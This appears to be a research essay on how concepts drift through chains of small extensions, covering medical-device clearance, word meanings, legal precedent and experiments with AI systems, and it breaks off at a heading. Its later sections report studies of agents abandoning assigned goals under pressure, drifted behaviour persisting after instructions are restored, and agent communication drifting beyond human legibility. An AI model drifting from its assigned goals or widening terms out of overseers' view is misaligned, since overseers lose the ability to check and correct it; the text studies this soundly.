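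This testing goes beyond asking whether two cases look alike, but companies do not always provide it. The summary for a Biomet hip system cleared by the FDA (2004) lists both clinical and non-clinical testing as "None provided". The law allows this when the technology is the same as the predicate's, and the summary describes it as similar or identical. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a study of robotic surgery systems by Liebeskind and colleagues, in which 27.9% of clearances had no supporting data. These findings may understate what the FDA saw, because companies write the public summaries and, as Shapiro complains, often keep them vague. Still, if companies can skip testing when a difference seems negligible, small differences could add up without anyone measuring their combined effect.

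Shapiro's evidence on safety comes from a dispute about recalls. In 2011, Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113 recalls of the most serious kind from 2005 to 2009. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 71% of them and devices with premarket approval for 19%, so the researchers concluded that premarket approval protected patients better. Shapiro replied that they had ignored how many devices take each route. If 98% of reviewed devices go through 510(k) and 2% through premarket approval, devices with premarket approval have about 13 times as many serious recalls per device as those cleared through 510(k).

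That comparison doesn't show that 510(k) review is safer, because devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with. Shapiro concedes in a footnote that the data can't separate the effect of the review from the riskiness of the devices. Serious recalls do seem uncommon. The 80 recalls of 510(k) devices over five years amount to roughly one for every 180 clearances, if the FDA cleared about as many devices each year as it did in 2013. But the rate could be higher among the devices that had drifted furthest.

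Replacing the system would also create much more work for the FDA and manufacturers. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals. If a tenth of the cleared devices had needed premarket approval instead, the agency would have had to approve more than seven times as many devices by that slower route. The FDA also can't normally use one company's premarket data to assess another company's device without permission, so manufacturers of similar products have to produce their own evidence from the beginning.

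Regulators have options other than comparison with a predicate or a full clinical trial. Kessler and Phillips describe the European system, in which every product has to meet a fixed set of safety and performance principles, regardless of what is already on the market. But manufacturers have to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so what the principles require can still change over time.

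At the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed the pathway, and in 2011 it recommended replacing it. The committee argued that comparing a device with any previously cleared one could not establish that the new device was safe and effective. It also said that it did not believe there was a public health crisis and was not suggesting that any particular cleared device was unsafe. Shapiro concludes that the committee's concern was theoretical. But even without a crisis, the comparison itself sets no limit on total change. The lack of a crisis suggests that other safeguards, such as testing, recalls and doctors' own choices, may have caught much of the harm.

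### Recalled ancestors and later harm

If predicate creep passed on dangerous designs, devices with recalled ancestors should fail more often than others. Such ancestors are common. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* examines 51 hip devices that the FDA approved between May 2019 and May 2020. Of these, 32 (63%) had a direct or indirect link to a predicate recalled for a design problem.

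That proportion is less alarming than it sounds, because large family trees make such links likely by chance. Of the 2,118 hip devices in the FDA's records from 1976 to 2020, only 34, or 1.6%, had a recall related to their design. If a device had 61 ancestors chosen at random from those records, the chance that at least one was among the 34 would be about 63%, rising to 79% with 95 ancestors, as in the ASR XL's family. Real ancestors are not a random selection, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests the observed 63% may reflect the size of the family trees as much as the spread of bad designs. Direct use of a recalled predicate seems much rarer, at about 4.3% in an estimate that Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite.

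A descendant may also have lost the feature that caused the recall. Pai looked for signs of this in insulin pumps, the product group with the most complaints, and found that descriptions of the most seriously recalled pumps were not very similar to those of pumps still on the market. This is weak evidence of safety, since a description may not mention the part that failed. A better test would compare later failure rates between devices with and without recalled predicates that are similar in type and age.

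The detailed histories can't show whether drift causes harm either, because researchers often choose devices that already have a bad reputation. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL after its recall, and Hines and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses in the system. Successful devices can also have long, complicated ancestries. To find out whether drift is harmful, researchers would need to measure displacement in devices that failed and in similar ones that did not.

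They would also have to separate change from harm, because companies often alter a device to improve it, and some of the distance between a modern implant and its oldest ancestor comes from those improvements. A new hip implant identical to the McKee-Farrar would have a displacement of zero, but its patients would probably need repeat surgery far more often than most hip implant patients.

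## How words and legal doctrines grow by analogy

Many everyday words have moved far from where they started, and so has the law on who pays when a badly made product injures someone, yet few people want to reverse either change. Distance from the first case therefore does not prove that a chain of extensions went wrong. There are long records of concepts growing case by case in languages and courts, and they give some idea of how to tell growth from error.

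### How a word reaches new things

Linguists call it *chaining* when a word spreads to a new item because the item resembles something the word already covers. The new item can then attract others. A well-known example from the linguist George Lakoff is *hon*, one of the classifiers that Japanese speakers must put between a number and a noun. They use *hon* mainly for long thin objects such as pencils, sticks and trees, but also for martial arts contests, which are fought with swords, and for medical injections, which require a needle. Both uses have a link to long thin objects, but as *Chaining and the growth of linguistic categories* (Habibi, Kemp and Xu, 2020) points out, a sword fight and an injection have little in common.

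Counting injections with *hon* is correct Japanese. The choice of classifier affects little besides whether the speaker is understood, so the category can spread a long way without harming anyone. Knowing how such categories spread is still useful, because the same habits of comparison may affect more consequential concepts.

The historical data can show which resemblance matters most. *Mental Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Meanings* (Ramiro, Malt and colleagues, 2017) compared five rules for predicting which sense a word will acquire next. The researchers first tried the rules on 15 random points standing for possible senses. For each rule, they added up the distances between each new point and whatever the rule linked it to.

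| A new sense should resemble | Total distance in the simulation |
|---|---|
| The first recorded sense | 9.9 |
| All earlier senses, on average | 6.9 |
| The most typical sense so far | 5.7 |
| The sense added just before | 3.8 |
| Whichever earlier sense is nearest | 2.9 |

Comparing a new sense with the one added just before it corresponds to previous-step review, while comparing it with the first sense treats that sense as an anchor example. Ramiro and colleagues tested the rules on more than 6,000 common English words, using a historical thesaurus that covers over 1,000 years. They used each rule to predict the order in which a word's other senses appeared, given its first sense. All five did better than chance, and the nearest-sense rule did best. A later journal version, *Algorithms in the historical emergence of word senses* (Ramiro, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018), also found that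 the nearest-sense rule predicted the order best.

The noun "game", for example, began in Old English with senses such as amusement and jest. By 1250 it could mean a plot, by about 1290 an animal that people hunt, and by 1848 the meat of such an animal. These senses form a tree with separate branches for hunting, scheming and sport. New senses often grew from old ones rather than from the most recent, so the latest sense is not necessarily the furthest from the first. But being able to branch from any earlier sense does not limit drift, just as being able to choose a predicate from decades of clearances does not limit it for a device company.

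The thesaurus study can't show how far a word's meaning can drift, because the rules only had to order the senses that each word eventually acquired. The options did not include senses that a word might have acquired but never did.

### All past cases count, but near ones count most

Habibi and colleagues set a harder task. When a new noun entered Chinese between 1951 and 2003, which of 127 classifiers would speakers use with it? "Referendum", for example, appeared around 2000 with the classifier *cì*, which speakers already used for nearby nouns such as "employment" and "speech". Some of the models looked at between one and ten of the nearest nouns. Another compared the new noun with a prototype, calculated as the average position of all the nouns that a classifier covered. The most successful model used every noun x that a classifier c already covered, and gave a new noun x* the score

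f(x* | c) = Σ exp(−d(x*, x)²)

where d is the distance between two nouns in a space of meanings. The model also favoured classifiers that already covered many nouns. That preference alone picked the right classifier 29.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing, so large categories tended to grow larger.

One unusual case has less influence under this formula than under the nearest-item rule. Suppose a new item lies 0.5 from a single member of category A and 0.7 from each of three members of category B. The nearest-item rule puts it in A. If no other items matter, the formula gives A a score of 0.78 and B a score of 1.84, so the item goes to B. A single unusual extension is therefore less likely to lead to further extensions in the same direction when another category already has several members nearby.

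In this model, an item at a distance of 0.5 counts for as much as 42 items at a distance of 2. Once a category has a cluster of members far from its origin, those members determine what joins next, and the original cases have almost no influence even though the model stores them all.

A simulation by Habibi and colleagues had a similar result. They started three categories from one random point each and let them compete for new points. Over 500 runs, the categories covered the largest area when all past items counted, a smaller area when each category's prototype was a moving average, and the smallest when the prototype stayed at the first point. But the fixed prototypes also produced categories that were harder to tell apart, probably because starting points that happened to be close together could not separate.

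The evidence is mixed on which rule people follow. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the nearest-item rule may have performed best in earlier studies because those studies measured similarity differently. They also warn that their prototype model was very simple. But Grewal and Xu (2020) also found that the all-items model fitted best for English adjectives. In *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, Yu and Xu (2025) found that the all-items model outperformed both the nearest-item and single-prototype models for English verbs and adjectives and for Chinese classifiers. A model that grouped past items into clusters did about as well. For verbs, it needed less than a thirtieth of the storage and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

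Yu and Xu also compared their models with people's ratings of how much 37 English words had changed between the early 19th century and the late 20th. The all-items model, one of the best at predicting the next extension, had a correlation of about zero with these ratings, while the cluster model reached 0.27 and the prototype model 0.25. With so few words, these correlations are weak evidence, but they fit the argument about previous-step review, because a model can predict each step well and still measure the whole change poorly.

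Word meanings therefore seem to drift further than they would if each new use had to resemble a fixed original, but less than if resembling one nearby case were enough. Competition between categories may explain much of this restraint. Every Chinese noun needs a classifier, so one classifier's category stops growing where another's has closer members. A reviewer who only has to decide whether something counts as consent has no competing category for the doubtful cases.

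### When concepts of harm widen

Psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) uses "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of concepts such as bullying, trauma and prejudice. Creep is "horizontal" when a concept extends to a new kind of case and "vertical" when it extends to milder cases.

In the 1970s, bullying meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, the concept later spread to adults at work, to shunning, to online messages, and to acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted someone of equal power. As in the consent example, each change drops a feature. If all these changes applied at once, a single thoughtless message between two managers could count as bullying.

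In *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, Vylomova and Haslam (2021) looked for concept creep in more than 800,000 abstracts from psychology journals, focusing on 1970 to 2017. They measured a concept's breadth by how much the contexts of its use differed from one another. Most of the five concepts they studied, including addiction and harassment, became broader and milder. This is good evidence that usage changed but weaker evidence of chaining, because researchers can widen a concept by publishing a new definition, and a word's contexts can become more varied when people study the same problem in new places.

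People also disagree about whether the widening is an error. Haslam calls its implications ambivalent. He thinks conceptual change is often well motivated but that creep can make ordinary experiences look like illness. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes one account, often associated with the political left, in which societies are noticing harm they used to tolerate, and an opposing one, often associated with the right, in which they are becoming over-sensitive. But the political division depends on the word. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, observes that conservatives often welcome broader uses of "censorship" and "cancelling", which progressives resist.

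Critics of creep often say it makes communication harder. If "sexual harassment" covers both a manager's threats and a remark in the street, people may lose sight of the difference. Supporters reply that the broader term lets people see what the two have in common. Kitsik doubts both arguments because speakers can always add detail, such as where the harassment happened and how serious it was. She thinks the dispute is really about attention. A problem that falls under a well-known heading attracts money and time, so the question is whether the new cases deserve them.

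Her reply works best when people are free to qualify what they say. But a reviewer or a court often has to answer yes or no, and the consequences depend on the label.

### From poison to a motor car

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) traces one such label, "inherently dangerous", through about a century of cases. In the 19th century, English and American courts generally held that someone who negligently supplied a faulty product owed nothing to injured people outside the contract. In 1842, an English court rejected the claim of a driver hurt when a mail coach broke down, because the man responsible for its repair had a contract only with the Postmaster General. One of the judges, Lord Abinger, feared "absurd and outrageous consequences" if outsiders could sue. Courts then made an exception for dangerous things and widened it over time.

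| Year | Case | Product | Could an outsider sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 | *Winterbottom v. Wright* (England) | Mail coach | No |
| 1851 | *Longmeid v. Holliday* (England) | Lamp | No |
| 1852 | *Thomas v. Winchester* (New York) | Poison with the label of a mild medicine | Yes |
| 1870 | *Loop v. Litchfield* (New York) | Wheel for a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | *Losee v. Clute* (New York) | Steam boiler | No |
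| 1882 | *Devlin v. Smith* (New York) | Painters' scaffold | Yes |
| 1909 | *Statler v. Ray* (New York) | Large coffee urn | Yes |
| 1916 | *MacPherson v. Buick* (New York) | Car | Yes |

Poison is dangerous even when it is well made, while a scaffold or a coffee urn is dangerous only if somebody builds it badly. By accepting these cases, the New York courts had dropped the feature that made poison special. The results had also become hard to reconcile, since a boiler seems at least as dangerous as an urn.

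Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Another company had made the wheel, but there was evidence that Buick had not inspected it and could have found the defect by a reasonable inspection. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that a product is "a thing of danger" if it is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made. If the manufacturer also knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without further tests, the manufacturer owes them a duty of care.

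Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, going back to the start of the chain of cases. The car had been travelling at only eight miles an hour, he wrote, and at that speed a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage. Under the old cases, the carriage maker would not have been liable to someone who had not bought the carriage from him. Bartlett was right that the law had moved far from the 1842 rule, but the majority answered that the rule no longer made sense.

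Many lawyers regard that answer as progress, for reasons that do not depend on the earlier cases about the coffee urn and the scaffold. Buick could inspect the wheel, and MacPherson could not. Under the old rule, Buick's duty was to the dealer, who, as Cardozo pointed out, was almost the only person certain not to use the car. Cardozo also based the duty on the law itself rather than on the contract of sale. The House of Lords reached a similar result in 1932, in a case about a snail allegedly found in a bottle of ginger beer. New York's decisions did not bind it, but Lord Atkin cited Cardozo's opinion with approval, so the agreement was not wholly independent.

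According to Levi, judges typically build up a legal concept by comparing cases, use it for a time as a more or less fixed category, and give it up when the comparisons have gone so far that the word no longer helps. "Inherently dangerous" had reached that last stage by 1916. Once it covered anything that could injure people if badly made, it excluded very little, and Cardozo in effect replaced it with the question of what harm a manufacturer could foresee.

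### What courts have that a reviewer may lack

A reviewer in 1916 who checked only the previous step would have compared a car with a coffee urn. The judges in *MacPherson* had the whole line of cases, opposing lawyers with a reason to point out its weaknesses, and a colleague who compared the car with the coach. They also had to publish their reasons. A losing party can often appeal to judges who took no part in the first decision, and a high court can usually overrule its own precedents, though the House of Lords did not allow itself to do so until 1966. Legislatures can replace the whole doctrine with a statute.

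Another of Levi's examples shows that these safeguards can fail for a long time. The Mann Act of 1910 made it a crime to transport a woman across state lines for prostitution, debauchery or "any other immoral purpose". In 1917, the Supreme Court applied it to two men who had taken their girlfriends from California to Nevada with no money involved. The majority relied partly on an earlier case about the same phrase in an immigration law. Three justices objected that Congress had aimed at commercial vice. In 1946, the Court extended the reasoning to members of a Mormon sect who travelled with their plural wives. Congress did not remove the phrase until 1986.

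The wording had stayed the same throughout, and both the purpose of the law and the dissent were on record. But a court can return to that purpose only if a majority of its judges want to.

Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) explains why one decision can make the next easier even when people could logically stop between them. Some first steps lower the cost of later ones, as when a city that has already paid for street cameras adds face recognition. A first step can also change attitudes, because people who know little about a subject may take the existence of a law as evidence that it is right, much as the students in the Finnish species experiment learned from official decisions. Once a rule treats one group well, excluding a similar group may seem unfair. People may also let each change pass because it matters little and objecting can make them look extreme.

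The last mechanism is the closest to previous-step review, but the others also matter because they change the circumstances of the reviewer's next decision. Suppose a company builds a system for inferring consent from continued use, as in C3. It then already has the engineers and data needed to predict consent in C4, and refusing C4 would waste the investment. A reviewer who compares only the two kinds of consent would not notice this pressure. Volokh thinks people should consider how likely a first step is to lead to a later one they oppose, but he does not conclude that they should oppose every first step.

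### Whether the subject stays the same

Some extensions are unavoidable because no definition foresees every case. Friedrich Waismann called this *open texture* in his paper "Verifiability" (1945). Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to an enormous size, or comes back to life after dying. Nothing in our present use of "cat" settles whether it is one. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. More exact rules can reduce vagueness, but an unforeseen case can still appear however many rules people add. The coach cases did not settle what to do about mass-produced cars sold through dealers, so the judges in 1916 had to make a choice whichever way they ruled.

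But a concept may change so much that people using it are discussing something else. P. F. Strawson objected that Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) replies that topics are coarser than the exact range of things a word covers, so that range can change, up to some limit, while the topic stays the same. People once expected a salad to be cold and mostly green, and the word now covers many other dishes. Even so, if someone in 1900 and someone today each say that they had salad for lunch, it seems natural to report that they said the same thing.

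This reply leaves a problem for chains of revisions. If "same topic" means strict identity, a chain that ends on a different topic must have changed topic at some step. If the boundary between topics is vague, that step is as hard to find as the point where a shrinking pile of sand stops being a heap. If "same topic" means only that two uses are close enough for the conversation at hand, each revision can keep the topic of the one before it even though the last use no longer shares a topic with the first.

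Cappelen's appeal to how people report speech helps only if they compare the first and last meanings directly. Suppose the company in the consent example promised its customers that it would use their data "only with consent", and meant only C0 by consent. It now uses their data whenever a model predicts that they would agree. Few customers would accept that the company promised this, even if each year's practice sounded much like the previous year's.

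Cappelen's critics disagree about what to use instead. Michael Prinzing (2018) argues for judging a revised concept by whether it does the same job as the old one. Jennifer Nado (2019) questions whether a new concept has to preserve the topic if it works well. Her view suits scientists who want a better tool, but it suits the company's customers much less because they relied on the old meaning when they handed over their data.

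### Telling growth from drift

If a concept has a job, one simple test is whether the last case still serves the purpose of the first. *MacPherson* does well if the purpose was to protect people from dangers that a supplier could foresee. The Mann Act cases do badly if the purpose was to suppress commercial prostitution, but a judge who describes that purpose as protecting public morals gets the opposite result. The result for consent also depends on how the purpose is described. If the purpose is to give people control over their data, C4 fails because nobody asks them. If it is to do what people want, an accurate prediction may serve it better than a consent form. Anyone applying this test has to settle on a description of the purpose before the chain begins, and unforeseen cases may still show that the description was too narrow.

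People who hold the original concept could judge the final case instead, as the company's customers did. They should see it next to the original examples but without the steps between, since seeing those steps would expose them to the same influence as the reviewer. Such people may be hard to find later, because someone who remembers the old practice may have adopted the new concept without noticing. *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* (2025) traced changes in the senses of about 100 words, and its main finding implies that older speakers do not simply keep the meanings they grew up with.

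Written records from the start would help, although the words in them can also change meaning. Xu et al. (2021) found that words for typical emotions had changed less than words for less typical ones, which suggests using typical cases in such records. However, the pattern did not hold consistently for birds. Original users can also be wrong. Lord Abinger would presumably have rejected *MacPherson*, and people who recognised only open hostility as prejudice might reject a good argument for including a hidden form of it. Their rejection would show that the concept had changed, but not whether the change was a mistake.

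Another test is to remove the intermediate cases and see whether any argument for the last one remains. *MacPherson* passes because Cardozo's point about who could inspect the wheel doesn't depend on the scaffold or urn cases. The usual defence of C4 fails because it relies on the company having already inferred consent from behaviour in C3. Of the three tests, this is the most directly useful against chained extensions, because it removes the support each step gets from the one before.

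It can still lead a reviewer to accept a case she should reject, or reject one she should accept. Once the chain has reached the final case, a skilled advocate or a capable AI system can usually think of a principle that covers it, and a reviewer who has followed the chain may find that principle more convincing than she would have at the start. Some legitimate reasons also depend on the chain. People may have relied on the intermediate decisions when making plans, and courts may have learned from those decisions that the feared consequences did not occur. If the company had tried C1 and found that customers understood the choice and rarely regretted it, that would be evidence for C1. The reviewer would have to separate what the earlier cases taught her from the fact that someone approved them.

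## Experiments with AI systems that build on their own earlier judgements

No published study appears to test an AI system that widens a concept over many steps while a reviewer compares each new case only with the last. The three-group experiment suggested for professional reviewers would not be hard to run with copies of a model that use their own verdicts as precedents. Existing experiments contain parts of this design. In some, a model decides a single case after reading precedents chosen by researchers. In others, text or labels pass through many steps, but researchers measure something other than the boundary of a concept.

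### Precedents that change settled verdicts

The experiments by Yao and colleagues come closest to a single extension step. In them, the recorded decisions on similar past cases changed a model's verdicts. On policies written for six fictional organisations, switching those decisions moved the approval rate by 53.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (the study's main model), 31.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

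The researchers had chosen requests that DeepSeek found borderline, but Luna, without precedents, decided 45 of the 65 requests under real companies' and agencies' policies the same way in all six tries. Switching the recorded decisions still moved its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points. A model that judges a case consistently on its own may therefore judge it differently at the end of a chain.

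The same study also found an opposing effect, in which seeing clearly approvable past cases made approval less likely. This could protect a concept if it mainly stopped requests that deserved refusal. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policies. Seeing the clearer cases lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests they agreed should be approved, and by 23.3 points on requests they agreed should be refused. With so few requests, the true difference between these two drops could be up to about 25 points in either direction, but nothing suggests that seeing clearer cases stops only the bad extensions.

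Earlier judgements can affect later ones even without a database of past cases. Temkit (2026), cited by Yao and colleagues, found that the positive or negative direction of earlier turns in a conversation shifted how 12 models later judged the same item, mostly when the models were uncertain.

*Case as Judge* (2026), a method for moderating online content, relies almost entirely on stored cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and casts one vote on any new item that meets it, and no language model reviews the result. If people label all the stored cases and the store never grows, no chain can form, because every new item has to resemble one of the originals. If the operator also stored the system's own verdicts, each one could vote on items that no original case matched, and the thresholds would limit the size of each step but not the total drift from the original cases.

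### Texts passed from model to model

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested longer chains, using text. A language model received a text written by a person and produced a new one, which became the input for the next copy of the model. Each chain had 50 steps, and each copy saw only the text just before it. Depending on the chain, the model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers used six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B, and 20 starting texts. They ran five chains for each combination of instruction, model and starting text, or 1,800 in total.

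The researchers tracked the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of the texts. In most conditions, these properties drifted further from their first-step values as the chain went on, especially when the instruction was open-ended, so testing only one step could mislead. When the models took inspiration from the previous text, Mistral-7B's texts looked less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

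To find out whether the drift would continue or settle, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain moves the property towards I/(1 − s), called an *attractor*. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. A text that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.66 after one chain and 0.56 after two, while a text that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.34 and then 0.44. Both approach 0.5. The fitted line predicted that the values would settle for every combination of model, instruction and property. Continuing a text produced the strongest pull towards an attractor, and rephrasing produced the weakest.

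This is better than unlimited drift, but a property can still settle far from where it began. In these chains, the pull was towards whatever the model tended to produce, rather than towards the original text. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. When the pull is strongest, the starting value has no influence on the final one.

The evidence for settling also has limits. Positivity split into two separate clusters for both Llama models, and a single line can't describe a chain that may end in either of two places. The four properties don't measure meaning either. A story could change its subject completely and keep its length and mood, or keep its meaning while its sentences became simpler. The experiment shows that small changes by a model can add up in one direction, but not whether a concept would widen.

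Some chains might narrow a concept. When developers train each model on the output of the previous one, rare kinds of output sometimes disappear, according to research that Perez and colleagues review. If unusual but valid examples of consent disappeared from the training data, later models might recognise only the most typical ones.

### Vocabulary that agents share

A group of agents can also change what words mean by using them. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), two language models communicate about coloured shapes in an artificial language that starts out random. They slowly make it more structured. New generations of agents are then added, each of which learns only part of the language. In one vocabulary from the paper, "wipisu" stands for one orange shape, one blue shape and one green shape of a different kind.

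Agents can succeed in such a game as long as they understand each other, even if they don't use words the way an outsider would. Two agents that handle a company's data could similarly come to use "consented" for people who a model predicts would agree. The agents would communicate as well as before, and each one's use of the word would reinforce the other's, even though nobody had asked those people.

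*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis prepared for the Australian government, lists communication that drifts "beyond human legibility" among the possible failures of groups of agents. A person would notice a message full of invented words, but would find it harder to notice that a familiar word had taken on a wider meaning, because every message would still be readable. To detect the change, a reviewer would have to check how the word was used against the facts of particular cases.

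### Small steps that keep a classifier accurate

A system that builds on its own judgements does not always go wrong. In *gradual self-training*, a classifier labels slightly changed data, retrains on those labels, and repeats this as the data change further. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this on American yearbook photographs. Their classifier learned to tell male from female students in photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only about 75% accurate on those from 1969 to 1973, probably because hairstyles and clothes had changed.

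The researchers also used a dataset of handwritten digits, in which the labelled images were upright and the test images were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Another dataset was artificial and contained two groups of points whose positions shifted over time. The table gives accuracy on the final data.

| Method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
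| Retraining on its own labels for the final data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Retraining on its own labels for all later data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The order of the steps made a large difference for the digits. When the classifier used the intermediate images all at once, it reached only 38%.

Small steps work here because of the *margin*, the distance between the classifier's boundary and the nearest examples. If every example moves by less than the margin, none crosses the boundary, so the classifier still labels all of them correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the boundary back to the middle of the gap between the two classes, which makes the next small shift safe too. A single large shift would carry many examples across the old boundary, and the classifier would learn from wrong labels. Gradual self-training and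 successful previous-step review both depend on a gap between cases, but in gradual self-training the gap moves with the data.

Real classifiers start with some errors, and these can grow. Kumar and colleagues proved that after one step

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

The loss runs from 0 to 1 and counts both wrong answers and correct ones that lie too close to the boundary. ρ is the size of the shift, 1/R is the margin, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could achieve on the new data. The sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows. The first factor is at least 2, even for a tiny shift. With an initial loss of 0.01, the bound could therefore exceed 1 by the seventh step and would no longer guarantee anything.

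The researchers also constructed an example in which the loss does grow exponentially, roughly doubling every two steps until it reaches 0.5. Mistakes accumulate faster here than they would if they were independent, because each wrong label helps to train the next classifier and can produce further mistakes.

### What later work changed

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much better bound for the same method under looser assumptions. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

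final error ≤ initial error + O(TΔ + T/√n)

where T is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between one dataset and the next, and n is the number of examples at each step. O(…) means "at most a constant times this amount". The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

The term TΔ is the path length, so a detour raises the bound even if the chain ends in the same place. Splitting a fixed path into more steps leaves TΔ unchanged, but each extra step adds sampling error. In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the final error fell and then rose as they added steps. Very small steps are therefore not always the safest, even when the chain helps.

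Later methods still require neighbouring datasets to differ only slightly. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) makes this assumption, and *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) identifies accumulated shift and the spread of wrong labels as important factors.

A more recent method, from *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), adds a check against the original examples. It keeps a fixed copy of the first classifier. At each stage, it transforms the original labelled examples to resemble the current data and penalises the system if the fixed classifier no longer gives the transformed examples their original labels. This resembles training methods that penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version.

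The new method reached 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits, compared with 83.8% for ordinary gradual self-training. Huang and colleagues included the penalty specifically to prevent what they call "semantic drift", but most of the gain came from other parts of the method, since accuracy was still 95.0% without the penalty. Removing it lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by a modest 2.3 points on average.

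### When a chain of small steps helps

Gradual self-training needs more than a small difference between one dataset and the next. In another test on rotated digits, Kumar and colleagues replaced a twentieth of the nearly upright images with strongly rotated ones at each stage, instead of turning the images gradually. The dataset changed slowly, but each replacement was a jump of about 55 degrees. Final accuracy was 33.5%, hardly better than the 33.0% for retraining on the final images alone. A reviewer who watches monthly averages could miss a similar jump. If a company moved 5% of its users each month from specific questions (C0) to predicted agreement (C4), the averages would change slowly even though the company treated each affected user completely differently.

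Retraining a classifier on its own labels may change it very little without *regularisation*, which discourages overconfident or needlessly complex solutions, because its predictions already match those labels. In one set of runs on rotated digits, accuracy was 84% with regularisation and firm labels, 46% without regularisation, and 44% when the classifier trained on probabilities instead of firm labels. Firm labels remove uncertainty, which helped here because most of them were correct. A memory that records a borderline case of consent simply as "approved" also removes uncertainty, but there is much less reason to think that the verdict was right.

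The theory also assumes that the share of examples in each class stays the same. This assumption fails when a concept widens, because the share of accepted cases rises.

The most important condition is that each label keeps its meaning. A 7 rotated by 60 degrees is still a 7, whatever label the classifier gives it, so the researchers could check the final labels against a known answer. But a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If someone continued the rotation that far and every step succeeded, the classifier would still label the image a 6. Whether that was right would depend on whether the label is meant to record what somebody wrote or what the mark now looks like.

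The consent example raises the same problem, because each step from C0 to C4 changes a feature that may be part of what consent means. An extension can be correct even when the new case looks very different from the original, as the rotated 7 shows, but the chain alone can't establish that it is correct. Huang and colleagues explicitly state that their method requires the meaning of each class to remain largely the same along the path.

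### Agents that drift from their instructions

Experiments on agents have measured drift in goals more often than drift in concepts. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt set a goal, such as reducing the portfolio companies' emissions, while emails and news articles encouraged a different one, such as profit. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible) by how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its assigned goal.

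Results varied greatly with the model and the prompt. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it only briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was linked to a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the record, which resembles the effect of precedents. However, this is only indirect evidence about concepts, because an agent can abandon a goal without changing the meaning of any word in it.

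*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) examined whether restoring an agent's original instructions also restores its behaviour. The agent began with a written description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to say that the agent was brief and decisive, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult tasks, such as deciding how to handle a suspicious payment.

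| Condition | Brief, decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, with memories | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration. About 94% of the change in thoroughness and in awareness of uncertainty also remained.

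Tallam calls this a narrow proof of concept. The agent and the judge came from the same model family, GPT-4.1, and five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. None of the four conditions included an agent that kept its original description throughout while storing memories of the same users. Those users liked quick answers, so their recorded preferences might have changed the agent's style even if nobody had edited its description.

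The result still suggests a practical danger for anyone trying to reverse a chain of extensions. A company could restore its written definition of consent to C0 but leave C1 to C4 in the system's memory as approved cases. The definition would look right to an inspector, but the stored cases would continue to influence new decisions.

### When the judge changes

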